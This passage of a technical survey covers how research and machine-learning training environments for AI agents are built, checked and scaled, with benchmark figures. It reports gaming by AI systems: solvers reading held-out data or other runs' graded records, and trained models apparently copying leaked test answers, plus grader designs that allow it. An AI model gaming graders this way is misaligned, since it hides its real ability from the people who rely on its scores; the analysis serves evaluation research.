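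Human experts found more. One expert with a relevant doctorate reviewed each of 90 environments on a scale of 1 to 5, and a panel of three AI judges rated the same ones:

| Quality | Experts | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Room to improve on the starting solution | 4.81 | 4.89 |
| Resistance to shortcuts | 4.09 | 4.67 |
| Faithfulness to the paper | 3.72 | 4.22 |
| Needs more than one good idea | 3.09 | 3.98 |

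Part of the gap in the last row comes from better information, because the experts had seen how solvers scored and the AI judges hadn't. Still, the complaint looks right. One expert noted that a search method supplied with the task covered about 69% of the range between start and target in five minutes on a CPU. When Wang and colleagues gave 120 of the environments to Claude Opus 5, its median score was 0.75 after one session of at most an hour and only 0.80 after three. A strong model may soon learn all it can from a task like that.

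Tasks were less faithful when the author agent simplified a problem to fit the budget. In one case, it replaced real recordings of brain activity with small synthetic arrays. The expert gave that task a 2, while the AI judges gave it an average of 4.5.

In 22 of 480 sequences of attempts, across four models and 120 environments, the solver also accessed material it shouldn't have, either held-out data or another run's graded record. Excluding these sequences hardly changed the models' scores, so the leak does little harm to RSI-Forge as a benchmark. Like any other loophole, it could do more harm in training.

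Scientist World had no human review at any stage. Its validation script rejects a reproduced result if the main number has the wrong sign, differs from the paper's by a factor of two or more, or, for measures such as accuracy, is off by 0.3 or more. An accuracy of 0.60 would therefore pass where the paper reported 0.85. The script also forbids the grader from importing the reproduced method's code, because the same grader has to work for other methods. In the normalization environment, an early builder followed that rule but had the grader load the method's trained checkpoint, which a verifier agent caught. It is unknown how many similar mistakes the verifiers missed, and the RSI-Forge reviews suggest that AI judges are somewhat generous.

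AutoSOTA mostly checks whether the reproduced number matches the published one, and Li and colleagues concede that this can miss code that doesn't implement the paper's method.

### Does training on these tasks work?

Wang and colleagues did not train an agent on RSI-Forge. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but only to propose ideas. They first trained it to imitate 1,000 examples of reasoning and research ideas from attempts in Scientist World. They then applied a form of GRPO to 1,500 ideas whose results were already recorded, so this stage needed no new experiments.

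For the test, each version of the model proposed one idea for each of ten papers it hadn't trained on, and GPT 5.6 Sol implemented all thirty ideas. A score of 0 means matching the paper's method, and 100 is the typical score of a reference group of frontier models. The median score rose from 41 before training to 84 after imitation and 106 after GRPO, while the mean rose from 51 to 63 and then to 90.

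This result is encouraging, but the test covered only ten papers with one idea each, so one lucky idea could change the mean a lot. The untrained model's ideas already beat the papers' methods by a fair margin, presumably because a much stronger model did all the coding and debugging. The result suggests that a model can learn from outcomes in these environments which ideas are likely to work. It is still unknown whether a model can learn to carry out the research in them.

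### Why software tasks are so much more plentiful

In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* announced a collection of about 365,000 tasks. The company, which rents out computing power and containers for training, put 23 existing sets of tasks behind one interface. About 198,000 are software engineering tasks, 28,600 are command-line tasks, and 137,600 are web search questions with no repository to set up. Scientist World and RSI-Forge together have 1,210 environments.

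A builder can sometimes get many software tasks from one working container. SWE-smith, the largest set in the collection, takes a working repository, inserts bugs and keeps the tests that catch them. Once the repository runs, adding another bug takes little extra work. SWE-smith's 83,519 tasks make up more than a third of the software and command-line total. Most other sets seem to need roughly one container per task, because the total without SWE-smith is about 143,000 tasks and Prime Intellect hosts a similar number of container images, about 135,000.

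The greater advantage of software tasks is that they come with an answer. Many start from a change that a project's developers accepted, which includes a working fix and often the tests for it. Prime Intellect could therefore check the tasks without a language model, by confirming that the tests fail on the unmodified code and pass with the known fix. The company retried failures up to ten times to separate unreliable tasks from broken ones.

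Even here, many tasks failed. Scale-SWE shrank from 20,181 tasks to 17,202, and Multi-SWE from 4,703 to 2,232. The causes included broken containers, tests that needed a network connection, and tasks that counted as solved before anyone had worked on them.

In a research task, the reproduced method serves as the known fix, but someone has to create it, and checking it means running an experiment whose result varies by chance. An advantage of research tasks is that a grader can measure prediction error regardless of how the agent reduced it. Tests taken from a real project may require a particular error message or function name, so a correct fix that differs from the original can fail. Prime Intellect's checks can't detect this problem because the original fix always passes its own tests.

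SWE-smith gets several tasks from one container, and builders of research environments could do the same by changing the metric, the dataset or the starting solution. The average Scientist World environment already contains 3.3 experiments and 32 metrics, half of them hidden, but combines them into a single task. Builders can also avoid most of the setup by making tasks from public datasets instead of papers.

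### Which papers become tasks

Wang and colleagues at Scale AI accepted a paper for RSI-Forge only if it had a numerical objective, a measured baseline, a metric that a script can compute, a method that fits the compute budget, room for improvement and a licence that allows redistribution. About one paper in five qualified. They excluded papers that trade one goal against another without a fixed limit on either, because grading requires a single ranking.

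For Scientist World, Lu and colleagues dropped theory, surveys, new datasets and papers that report a finding but no method. They ranked the rest by

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{q}{10}\left(1 - \frac{r}{10}\right)}$$

where $q$ is the paper's quality and $r$ the difficulty of reproducing it, both scored by a language model from 0 to 10. Difficulty includes the compute and running time. An excellent but expensive paper with $q = 9$ and $r = 8$ gets 0.42, while a decent and easy one with $q = 6$ and $r = 2$ gets 0.69. Lu and colleagues then balanced the selection across 18 subject categories, which keeps any one topic from crowding out the rest but does nothing for expensive papers.

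This leaves a biased sample of research. An agent trained on it would see many small improvements to a known metric and few, if any, large training runs. It would seldom have to explain a puzzling result or decide what to measure. Some builders try to capture more of this, for example by having an agent replicate a paper's figures. Other work has to be changed to become a task. Because running time depends on the machine, Scientist World doesn't score it, so a paper about making models faster becomes a task about reducing the number of arithmetic operations, which often isn't the same goal on real GPUs.

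Papers also mostly report methods that worked, so an environment built from one usually starts from a problem on which somebody has already found an improvement. Researchers have no such assurance and spend much of their time on directions that lead nowhere. An agent trained only on problems where improvement is possible has little chance to learn when to give up on one.

Only six of RSI-Forge's 180 main environments are in machine learning, which also limits its use for training machine learning researchers. The rest cover 17 other fields, from robotics to quantitative finance. They may still teach general habits, such as checking whether a gain exceeds the noise, but nobody has tested whether those habits transfer.

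There are enough suitable papers. Lu and colleagues estimate that about 1,500 appear each month in the categories they cover, or 18,000 a year. But nearly all of them will have experiments that need little compute, and the held-out papers in the Qwen3-8B test came from the same selected population. Training on small experiments might prepare an agent for large ones, but that test didn't measure this.

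### Working without the internet

Downloading files during a rollout is becoming less feasible, though it would save the builder a lot of packaging. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access. For such a system, the builder has to package everything a research task needs or host it on a server inside the same closed network.

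The container can hold the code and its packages. Containers in ResearchEnvBench averaged between 6 and 7 gigabytes, so a thousand separate ones would take up 6 or 7 terabytes before any data (an inference, and less if they share layers). Docker Hub, the public library where most people get containers, limits how fast anyone can download them. Prime Intellect says a thousand simultaneous rollouts would hit that limit immediately, so it keeps copies next to the machines that run them.

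Scientist World's packager replaces every local file with a script that downloads it from a public source, and the validation script rejects code that refers to folders on the original cluster. This makes an environment easy to share, but the scripts need an internet connection. A lab that trains without internet access would have to run them beforehand and store the files, then do this again whenever an environment changed. RSI-Forge environments often avoid the problem by generating their data with code, though this makes the data somewhat less realistic, as the synthetic brain recordings showed. RSI-Forge's solvers worked in containers that could connect only to the language model.

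An agent may also need a package that the builder didn't foresee. AutoSOTA's containers have no direct internet access, so its agents install packages and fetch models from mirrors, which are local or approved copies of public collections. A closed lab could run its own mirrors, but they would have to include the compiled packages that caused so much trouble in ResearchEnvBench, in versions that match the lab's GPUs.

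Reading the literature is harder to replace. BrowseComp-Plus, one of the search sets in Prime Intellect's collection, pairs 830 questions with a fixed library of 100,195 web documents and a search tool that covers only those. A similar library of papers would let a research agent look up earlier work offline. The builder would have to remove the paper behind each task, and probably later papers that describe its method, or the agent could look up the answer. Preventing this would be nearly impossible with live internet access, so on this point a closed environment tests research ability better than an open one. Removing the paper doesn't help if the model's original training data included it, which is a good reason to build tasks from recent work. All of RSI-Forge's papers date from 2026.

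## Generating tasks from public datasets

Starting from a dataset instead of a paper avoids most of the trouble with old research code. The dataset already loads, and a language model can invent a research problem around it and write new code that uses only the packages already in the container. This could also relieve a shortage of tasks. *ML-Agent* (2025), an early attempt to use reinforcement learning to train a model for machine learning work, had nine training tasks, all from two existing benchmarks.

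### How ML-AutoResearch makes a task

Cai and colleagues built ML-AutoResearch to generate tasks without human help. GPT-5 does the writing at every stage:

1. GPT-5 lists machine learning topics in batches of 20, such as contrastive sentence embedding or tabular anomaly detection. Each request includes earlier topics so that it doesn't repeat them.
2. For each topic, GPT-5 describes a task, picks a metric and names a dataset. A program looks for that dataset on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing datasets and models, and takes the closest match. If nothing is close enough, the pipeline drops the topic. Otherwise it fetches a few example rows, so that GPT-5 can write code for the columns the data really has. Topics such as game theory need no dataset and skip the search.
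3. GPT-5 writes a configuration file, a baseline and an evaluation script. Its instructions ask for code that runs in under 30 minutes on one workstation GPU, with a simple baseline that leaves room for improvement.
4. GPT-5 attempts the task once in MLGym, an open framework for running research agents. The task passes if nothing crashes and the evaluator returns a finite number.

When a task fails the last step, GPT-5 tries again. With a fixed probability, it sees the error log and repairs the code. Otherwise it starts over from the same description and dataset, without the log. Cai and colleagues found that mixing the two approaches produces more working tasks, because always repairing tends to preserve a flawed design and always restarting throws away code that was nearly right. After a set number of failures, the pipeline discards the task.

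Of 1,000 topics, 914 passed the dataset stage, and 555 of those passed the trial run. The other 359 never produced a working environment or a valid configuration.

### Why a task that runs may be ill-posed

The trial run tests only whether a task executes. A well-posed task also needs a score that rises if and only if the agent does the intended work. Cai and colleagues print one randomly chosen task in full, and it doesn't meet this requirement.

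The task uses HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The agent must answer each question and identify the sentences that support the answer. The baseline uses no machine learning. It answers "yes" to any question that begins with a word like "is" or "did", answers every other question with the title of the first document, and cites the opening sentences of the first two documents. It scores 0.022 out of 1. Almost any trained model would beat that, so beating the baseline is poor evidence of research skill.

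A worse problem with the grader is that an agent could get a perfect score by copying the correct answers into its submission with a few lines of code. The evaluation script downloads HotpotQA's public validation set, which includes those answers, and the baseline loads the same set to get the questions. The evaluation script is read-only, but this doesn't prevent copying because the agent doesn't need to edit the script. The pipeline accepted this task because everything ran and the score, 0.022, was finite.

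The same distinction applies to the 195 tasks on which GPT-5 never improved the baseline, including the 72 without a valid solution. Cai and colleagues take these failures as a sign that the tasks reach the limits of GPT-5's ability, which is probably true of some of them, but a pass rate of zero can have other causes. When a strong model can't produce one valid submission in up to 256 attempts, the task itself may be broken. The infrastructure was certainly unreliable. Cai and colleagues report evaluator timeouts and unstable containers, and they collected about 34,000 rollouts (61 per task), whereas 256 per task would have made 142,000. On the other 123 tasks, the baseline may already be close to the best possible result, or the metric may hardly respond to a better method.

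In reinforcement learning, the HotpotQA task would do more harm than an impossible task, because rollouts that copy the answers would get the highest advantage in their group.

### What models learned from the generated tasks

Cai and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models to imitate about 17,000 GPT-5 rollouts that beat the baseline and fit in the training window. Because they trained by imitation, their results don't show how well the tasks would work for reinforcement learning.

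They tested the models on MLGym's own 13 tasks. The measure, AUP, is the area under a curve that shows, for each factor, the share of tasks on which an agent comes within that factor of the best method's score. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three evaluation seeds.

| Model size | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.911 ± 0.010 | 0.963 ± 0.024 | 5.7% |
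| 8 billion | 0.892 ± 0.037 | 0.973 ± 0.066 | 9.1% |
| 14 billion | 0.929 ± 0.020 | 0.984 ± 0.036 | 5.9% |

The 8B model gained 0.081 with a standard deviation of 0.066, so three runs don't give a precise estimate of the gain. When Cai and colleagues repeated the training itself with three seeds, the average gain was 4.4% at 8B and 4.0% at 14B, about as large as the standard deviation in each case. *AI Scientist Via Synthetic Task Scaling*, an earlier version of the work, had reported 9% at 4B and 12% at 8B. The effect is probably real, since it appears at every size, but for the larger models about 4% looks like a better estimate than 9%.

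Much of the improvement comes from submitting a valid result more often. The untrained 8B model did so in 21 of its 39 runs, and the trained one in 38. Results are more mixed on tasks that the untrained models could already complete. The 8B model's house-price predictions improved slightly, but the 14B model's score on the game Breakout fell from 48 to 40.

Some of the scores after training are also implausibly high. CIFAR-10 is a standard test of sorting small images into ten categories. The trained 8B model averaged 0.667 over three runs, one of which was invalid and counted as zero, so the other two must have scored essentially 100%. Even the best published classifiers make some mistakes on CIFAR-10. The trained 14B model has the same average, and its image captioning results are consistent with two perfect runs out of three, which would mean its captions matched the reference captions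 word for word. The untrained models had no such scores on these tasks.

The trained models most likely found the test answers and submitted them. They may have learned this from GPT-5, if it did the same on generated tasks like the HotpotQA one. A comparison of filters supports this explanation. A model trained on unfiltered rollouts had no valid result on CIFAR-10 and scored 10% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar test with pictures of clothes. A model trained only on rollouts that beat the baseline scored 100% on both. Cai and colleagues present this filter as a way of removing noisy data, but when models can find the answers, keeping only high-scoring rollouts also favors those that cheated.

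Not all of the gain can be cheating. On MLAgentBench, a separate benchmark where the trained 14B model had a more believable CIFAR-10 score of 0.87, its average over the benchmark rose from 0.13 to 0.42. (That average also varied a lot, from 0.21 to 0.58 across three seeds.)

### What Kaggle competitions provide

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning competitions. An organiser supplies the data and a metric, participants upload predictions, and a leaderboard ranks them. Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, turned more than 200 finished competitions into tasks, with 150 for training and 50 for evaluation. Each task keeps the competition's description, data and metric, along with a snapshot of its leaderboard. The reward is

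$$s = 1 - \frac{p}{N}$$

where $p$ is the position that the agent's submission would have taken among $N$ entries. A submission that would have come 100th out of 1,000 gets 0.9. (Competitions have a public and a private leaderboard, and the reward averages the two.)

This solves two problems with the HotpotQA task. The agent has to compete with people who were trying to win, rather than with a baseline that answers "yes", and the reward has the same scale on every task, whatever the metric. The reward also differs between mediocre and good solutions, so rollouts in a group will seldom get identical scores.

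Kaggle doesn't always release a competition's test answers, so MLE-Dojo sometimes has to make a new test set from data with known labels. Because the human scores still come from the original test set, the agent's rank against humans is then only an estimate. In the experiments, the agent could also see its test score after every submission, so it could tune its solution to the test set until it reached the 15-step limit.

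### Inventing competitions from Kaggle datasets

Kaggle also hosts many datasets that never had a competition. *MLE-Smith* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) generates new tasks from these, much as ML-AutoResearch does with Hugging Face. The tasks have real data but no leaderboard of human scores.

MLE-Smith checks more than whether a task runs. One agent proposes up to three tasks for a dataset, another builds them, and a third converts them to a standard format. The builder must take labels from the data itself and rename files whose names reveal their labels. Scripts then check the structure, and a language model looks for leaked answers and shortcuts. The HotpotQA task might well have failed the review for leaked answers. Finally, an agent tries to solve the task in at most ten steps. The agent has to beat a trivial solution, and the metric has to reflect the quality of the method.

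The pipeline generated 807 tasks from 300 datasets, and the verified collection has 606 tasks from 224 datasets. Each task cost $0.78 on average, less than 0.5% of the $200 at the low end of the usual market range.

The evidence that these tasks are good is weaker than it looks. Qiang and colleagues rated eight language models on 50 MLE-Smith tasks and 50 MLE-Dojo tasks, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.98. But the models ranged so widely in ability, from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, that most sensible sets of tasks would rank them similarly. The paper also takes steadily rising scores as a sign that agents can make progress on the tasks, but it plots each agent's best score so far, which can't fall. Neither result would reveal a leaked answer, and Qiang and colleagues did not train a model on the tasks.

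### Training on Kaggle tasks

There is better evidence for training on converted competitions. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, built an automated pipeline, the Kaggle-MLE Factory, that selects old competitions, makes a hidden test set and writes the scoring code. Its checks include whether the same examples appear in both the training and test data. People then reviewed the 160 resulting tasks and removed six that still had faulty labels or scoring. That is under 4%, but these tasks had already passed through automatic validation and repair. (*Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes a factory of the same name and also has people review the tasks before use.)

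Du and colleagues combined the remaining 154 tasks with 134 from MLE-Dojo and others based on scientific papers. They trained an open model with 35 billion parameters and tested it on 22 competitions that it hadn't trained on. The medal rate is the share of attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal:

| Stage of training | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 37.9% |
| Imitation on general coding and tool use | 47.0% |
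| Imitation on machine learning and science tasks | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.7% |

The last row shows a gain from reinforcement learning on live runs, which Cai and colleagues' work lacks. The leaderboards helped here too, because the reward depended on which medal a submission would have won. Since the test also consisted of Kaggle competitions, it mostly measures skill at that kind of problem. But some of the skill carried over to 12 tasks that involved improving one component of an algorithm, where the model's average score rose from 0.322 to 0.425.

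### The parts of research that are missing

The organiser of a Kaggle competition has already decided what to predict, which data to use and how to measure success. Researchers have to make these decisions themselves, and a bad choice can make the rest of their work worthless. ML-AutoResearch and MLE-Smith have a language model make these decisions, but the agent in training still receives a fixed question and metric. It gets no practice at choosing a question or designing an evaluation, and no reward for noticing that an evaluation is bad. On the HotpotQA task, an agent that reported that the answers were exposed and then trained a model without using them would score lower than one that copied them. Tasks that reproduce published papers also fix the question and metric, but they at least start with a question that a researcher thought worth asking.

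Generated tasks may also require less judgement than expert-written ones. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) compares 37 expert-written physics tasks with 47 that a pipeline generated from papers and datasets. Agents averaged 1.88 rubric points on the expert-written tasks and 3.07 on the generated ones, even though an expert had reviewed the generated tasks. This is probably because the generated tasks were narrower and involved fewer decisions that depend on knowledge of the field.

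Generating tasks cheaply also does little to reduce the cost of running them. MLE-Dojo and MLExpert both allow up to 12 hours per attempt. At $2.74 an hour, 320 attempts of that length on one GPU would cost about $10,500, so a build cost of $0.78 hardly matters. Cutting down the data would make attempts faster, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it also breaks the fixed test set and invalidates the leaderboard. They generate tiny synthetic datasets instead, which means giving up both the real data and the comparison with human competitors.

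## Making experiments small enough to run inside training

A developer can make a rollout cheaper by using less hardware or by running less computation on it. Either choice also affects what the agent learns, because it practises only on experiments that fit within those limits.

### Sharing GPUs between rollouts

The simplest arrangement reserves one GPU for each rollout from start to finish. Small experiments leave most of that GPU unused, so *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) gave each rollout a seventh of an H200 GPU. Each slice has its own memory and processing units, so a program that runs out of memory in one slice doesn't affect the others.

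Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, an agent with 27 billion parameters, to recreate missing figures from published papers. Each update used ten tasks with eight rollouts apiece, and in slices those 80 rollouts fit on 12 GPUs. The time limit was 30 minutes for the first 382 updates and an hour for the rest, up to update 659. That makes about 52,700 rollouts and at most 5,300 H200-hours of experiments. Even at the H100 price of $2.74 an hour, the slices would cost about $15,000, and whole GPUs would cost over $100,000. (This leaves out the GPUs that ran and updated Faraday, the grading, and the tokens of OpenAI's Codex, which Faraday used as a coding tool.)

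Shorter experiments also leave a reserved GPU idle for a larger share of the rollout. Suppose the model takes 30 seconds to produce each action. The GPU is then idle 13% of the time if each experiment takes 196 seconds, and 68% of the time if each takes 14 seconds. Making the experiments 14 times faster therefore makes the whole rollout only about five times faster.

LinkedIn avoids much of this waste by separating the agent from the GPU. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang et al., 2026) describes agents that build and tune the company's production models. An agent's workspace lasts up to seven days, but the agent requests a GPU only when it has an experiment to run and releases it afterwards. The GPUs come from a pool of running machines, partly on capacity borrowed from production. A production job can interrupt an experiment, but the agent keeps its files and its record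 of results. This should work well for experiments that take minutes or hours, but for a 14-second experiment, moving the data to a new GPU could take longer than the run.

Sharing also creates queues. Falck and colleagues set separate quotas for whole GPUs, slices and machines without GPUs, and rank jobs by priority when training and evaluation compete. CPUs and memory can also run short, since experiments need them to load and prepare data. *TideSand* (2026) describes a system that runs many sandboxes on one machine and holds back any model reply containing a command until the machine has room. Starting late does little harm, but an experiment slowed by other sandboxes may hit its time limit and get a lower score for reasons unrelated to the agent's work.

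Long experiments also tie up the GPUs that run the language model. The server caches everything the model has read in a session so that it doesn't have to process the text again. According to *SAGA* (2026), this cache takes 2 to 12 gigabytes for a 32,000-token session with a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper describes pauses ranging from 50 milliseconds for code that runs locally to 30 seconds or more for calls to web services. During a 200-second experiment, the server must either hold the cache the whole time or discard it and rebuild it later.

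### Time limits and the price of time

Developers also have to decide what happens to a rollout that runs out of time. Falck and colleagues grade whatever exists at the deadline, which gives the agent a reason to finish a figure early and improve it afterwards. Zhou and colleagues limit each execution to 90 seconds during training and exclude a rollout from the update if its code takes longer, so the agent isn't penalized for writing slow code.

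Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, charge for time directly. If a script scores $r$ and runs for $\delta$ seconds, its reward is

$$\tilde{r} = r - \hat{\rho}\,\delta$$

where $\hat{\rho}$ is an estimate of how much score per second the agent could earn with its best scripts so far. At a rate of 0.001 per second, a script that scores 0.80 in 100 seconds gets 0.70. A script that scores 0.85 in 300 seconds gets only 0.55.

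With the formula alone, a script that crashes on its first line can earn a higher reward than one that works. The crashed script scores nothing but takes almost no time, so its reward is close to zero, while a working script's reward is negative if its time penalty exceeds its score. Tian and Yang therefore treat every failed script as if it had run for the full time limit and give it a penalty of 10.

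Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 22 tasks from MLE-bench, OpenAI's collection of converted Kaggle competitions, using a reward that accounted for running time as well as score. Given the same running time, it did 19.2% better on average than a model rewarded for score alone, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest gains. On one text task, it ran logistic regression for 5 seconds and got an error of 0.469, while the model rewarded for score alone trained 1,200 decision trees for 13 seconds and got an error of 0.727.

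This comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the test measures score within a time budget and the reward penalises time spent. The penalty could also teach an agent to neglect methods that improve slowly but end with better results, which is a real danger when the experiment involves training a neural network.

### How SandMLE builds small tasks

Zhou and colleagues reduce the data instead. They started from 60 MLE-bench competitions with an average of about 4 million examples each, and they argue that data size is the main reason the experiments are slow. Their system, SandMLE, uses language models in four roles to turn these seeds into small synthetic tasks:

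1. The Data Strategist reduces a competition to its structure, such as the type of data and the number of categories. It moves that structure to a new subject, adds a difficulty such as blurred images, and specifies a hidden rule that links measurable features to labels. It also limits the dataset to between 50 and 200 samples and chooses baseline methods of increasing strength.
2. The ML Developer writes a program that generates the samples, labels them with the hidden rule and sets some aside as a test set. The program then trains the baselines, and their scores become the thresholds for bronze, silver and gold.
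3. The MLOps Engineer writes the grader and tries it on a file of random predictions.
4. The Technical Writer produces the instructions, without the test answers.

In one seed competition, entrants identify the species of animals in wildlife camera photographs. SandMLE turned it into a task about road damage, with 147 generated images that imitate those from a camera on a moving vehicle. A program draws a road texture, adds cracks or potholes, and blurs each frame in a sequence more than the one before. The severity label depends on the amount of edge and contrast in the image, and enough blur changes the label from minor damage to "intact". A good solution has to undo the blur, combine frames, or find features that survive the blur.

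Zhou and colleagues began with 1,200 task drafts. The data program eventually worked for 1,119 of them, and the grader for 1,106. A final check required the medal thresholds to be in strict order and the gold threshold to beat random predictions. This left 912 tasks, 848 for training and 64 for validation.

### Why not cut down the original data?

The human scores on a Kaggle leaderboard come from people who trained on all the data and predicted one fixed test set. Cutting the wildlife competition to 150 training photographs would be much simpler than inventing a new task, but the agent would probably finish near the bottom however well it worked, so every rollout in a group might get nearly the same reward. Shortening the test set would also make the comparison invalid, because the human scores would be based partly on images the agent never had to classify.

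SandMLE's thresholds are attainable because the baselines use the same small dataset. However, "gold" means only that the agent beat a baseline chosen by a language model.

Small test sets also make the scores noisy. If a third of the 147 road images are for testing, a classifier that is right 60% of the time would have a standard error of 7 percentage points on those 49 images. The task uses an average over categories, which is noisier still when some categories have only one or two test images. Its silver and gold thresholds are 0.55 and 0.68, so luck could easily move a solution from one medal to the next. Noise may also be one reason 194 tasks failed the final check, since two baselines can rank in the wrong order by chance on a tiny test set.

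With code written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the mean execution time fell from 196 seconds on the original competitions to 14 on the synthetic tasks. A rollout's maximum of 20 executions therefore takes about 5 minutes instead of 65. Training consisted of 100 updates, each with 16 tasks and four rollouts per task. If all 6,400 rollouts used 20 executions, they would take about 510 GPU-hours, compared with almost 7,000 at the original speed. Zhou and colleagues gave each task a whole H200, which seems generous for 147 images, so giving each task a slice of a GPU might have reduced GPU use further.

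### Results on real competitions

The test used 22 MLE-bench competitions that were not among the seeds, with real data and up to four hours per execution. Zhou and colleagues tried the trained models in several scaffolds, meaning the programs that run a model in a loop and decide what information it gets at each step. Training used only ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning, action and observation. The table converts their percentages into the number of competitions with a medal:

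| Model | Scaffold | Medals before | Medals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | ReAct | 3 | 5 |
| 14 billion | ReAct | 4 | 5 |
| 14 billion | AIDE | 6 | 7 |
| 14 billion | AIRA | 2 | 5 |
| 30 billion | ReAct | 3 | 6 |
| 30 billion | AIDE | 3 | 3 |
| 30 billion | AIRA | 4 | 6 |

The smallest model went from three medals to five, an increase from 13.6% to 22.7% that the paper gives as a relative gain of 66.9%. One or two lucky results could account for much of the gain in any single row. But the medal count rose in six of the seven rows and never fell, so the training probably helped.

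The exception is the 30-billion-parameter model in AIDE, which won three medals both before and after training but went from two golds to one. This row contradicts the paper's statement that the trained models beat the originals in every scaffold. AIDE stores candidate programs in a tree and decides which of them to extend, so a model that has become better at trial and error may have less opportunity to use that skill there. Scores on MLE-Dojo, the other set of Kaggle tasks, fit this explanation. The 30B model's average rose from 29.1 to 38.6 in MLE-Dojo's own scaffold but only from 26.0 to 28.7 in AIDE, and the 14B model's average hardly changed in AIDE.

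Zhou and colleagues also trained models to imitate 60 rollouts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the seed competitions. In ReAct, those models won three, four and five medals, in order of model size, while the SandMLE models won five, five and six. This isn't a fair comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning, because the first used 60 examples and the second used thousands of rollouts. The most useful comparison would be with reinforcement learning on the original competitions, which would show how much the agent loses by practising on small ones. Zhou and colleagues didn't run it, presumably because each rollout would take 65 minutes to execute.

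### Which skills small experiments can teach

Code that handles 150 samples can fail for most of the same reasons as code that handles a million. It may read the wrong column, give a network inputs of the wrong shape, or write predictions in the wrong format. Small tasks should therefore be good practice for debugging and building a complete pipeline, and the results support this. The 30B model in ReAct submitted valid predictions in 15 of the 22 competitions before training and in all 22 afterwards. It beat the median human in four competitions before training and eight afterwards, so it learned more than the file format.

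These skills also held up when the running time rose from 90 seconds per execution in training to four hours in the test. A version of the 30B model that had both kinds of training kept improving when Zhou and colleagues allowed it 30 steps instead of 20. With still more steps it got worse, because the session no longer fit in its context window.

An agent can learn some of how to read results from small runs, such as that a falling training loss with a rising test loss means overfitting. Because small runs take little compute, it can also learn to repeat an experiment before believing the result, but a grader that rewards one noisy score may teach it to trust a single run.

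Small tasks are a poor guide to which method to choose for large ones. With 147 generated images and a fixed labelling rule, an agent may do best by measuring edges and fitting a simple classifier, but with nearly 200,000 photographs, a large neural network that learns its own features would normally do better. Small tasks also leave out some problems entirely. An agent on one GPU gets no practice at splitting a model across machines, recovering a week-long run after a hardware failure, or deciding whether to use 1,000 GPU-hours on one large run or a hundred small ones.

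Falck and colleagues argue that finding a small version of an experiment is a research skill. In their tasks, when the full experiment doesn't fit in the hour, the agent has to find the most faithful version that does. In one case, the figure showed how the amount of training data affects a model that predicts forces between atoms. Faraday repeated each data size five times and reported the spread, while Codex alone, in its best rollout, ran each size once. But a smaller experiment can fail to test the original claim. Falck and colleagues asked researchers who had written four of the papers to look at Faraday's work. Their feedback included praise for a "nice and clever toy task design" and a complaint that "the problem selected is probably too easy".

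### Agents that train language models

An agent that trains language models is doing work closer to what a software feedback loop would depend on. According to *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an agent that starts from an existing model must plan repeated attempts, build suitable data, keep training runs stable, evaluate the saved versions and keep track of everything over many hours.

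A small open project covers part of that work at low cost. Danau5tin's *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)* describes an agent that writes complete reinforcement learning jobs, including the data, the grader and the settings. Each job trains a model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and the agent's reward depends mainly on how well that model does on a hidden test. The project ran about 1,750 such jobs. If they averaged half an hour on one H100, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would have cost about $2,400.

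*AI Trains AI* (2026), an article about the project, reports that the agent's early gains came mostly from submitting fewer invalid jobs, and that the models it trained improved only in the second half of the run. The agent also learned to start from the larger model, a sensible but obvious choice that it made in 42% of jobs at first and 95% later. On a type of task absent from training, its mean reward rose from 0.399 to 0.545 after 34 updates, then fell to 0.49 after 54, with ten attempts at each point.

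Each job went into a GPU queue and ran once, and the agent never saw the outcome. This limits the compute each rollout needs, but the agent can't practise most of what Yu and colleagues list, such as revising a plan after a disappointing run. The project also had a grading failure that small scale did not prevent. In an earlier run, a component worth 0.4 of the reward never worked because it looked for a function's name in the wrong place, yet the reward still rose. The developer found the bug, discarded the trained agent and started again.

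Tian and Yang tried a task on more hardware, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which the goal is to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on eight GPUs as fast as possible. Their 4B agent proposed changes and a much stronger model wrote the code. A three-minute attempt on eight H100s would use 0.4 GPU-hours and cost about $1.10. With the same time budget, the agent penalized for time got below 3.28 by a margin 85.7% larger than that of the agent without the penalty, though the difference in loss itself may be small. The task uses several GPUs, but the starting code already divides the work between them.

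### Whether small-scale findings hold at large scale

Small tasks reward good research if the changes an agent finds to improve a small model usually improve a large one too. Otherwise, they train the agent to find improvements that disappear in larger models.

Evidence from language model training is mixed. *DataDecide* (Magnusson et al., 2025) trained models of several sizes on 25 collections of text. In about 80% of pairs, the collection that gave the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. That is good enough to be useful, but a grader using the small models would prefer the wrong collection about one time in five. Repeating the small runs wouldn't correct all of these errors, because some collections may really be better for small models and worse for large ones.

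An improvement found on a small model can also persist on a larger one but shrink. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW, at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. An agent that tested them on the small model would be right to prefer them but would overestimate their benefit about fourfold. Both comparisons span roughly a tenfold difference in model size, and frontier models are far larger.

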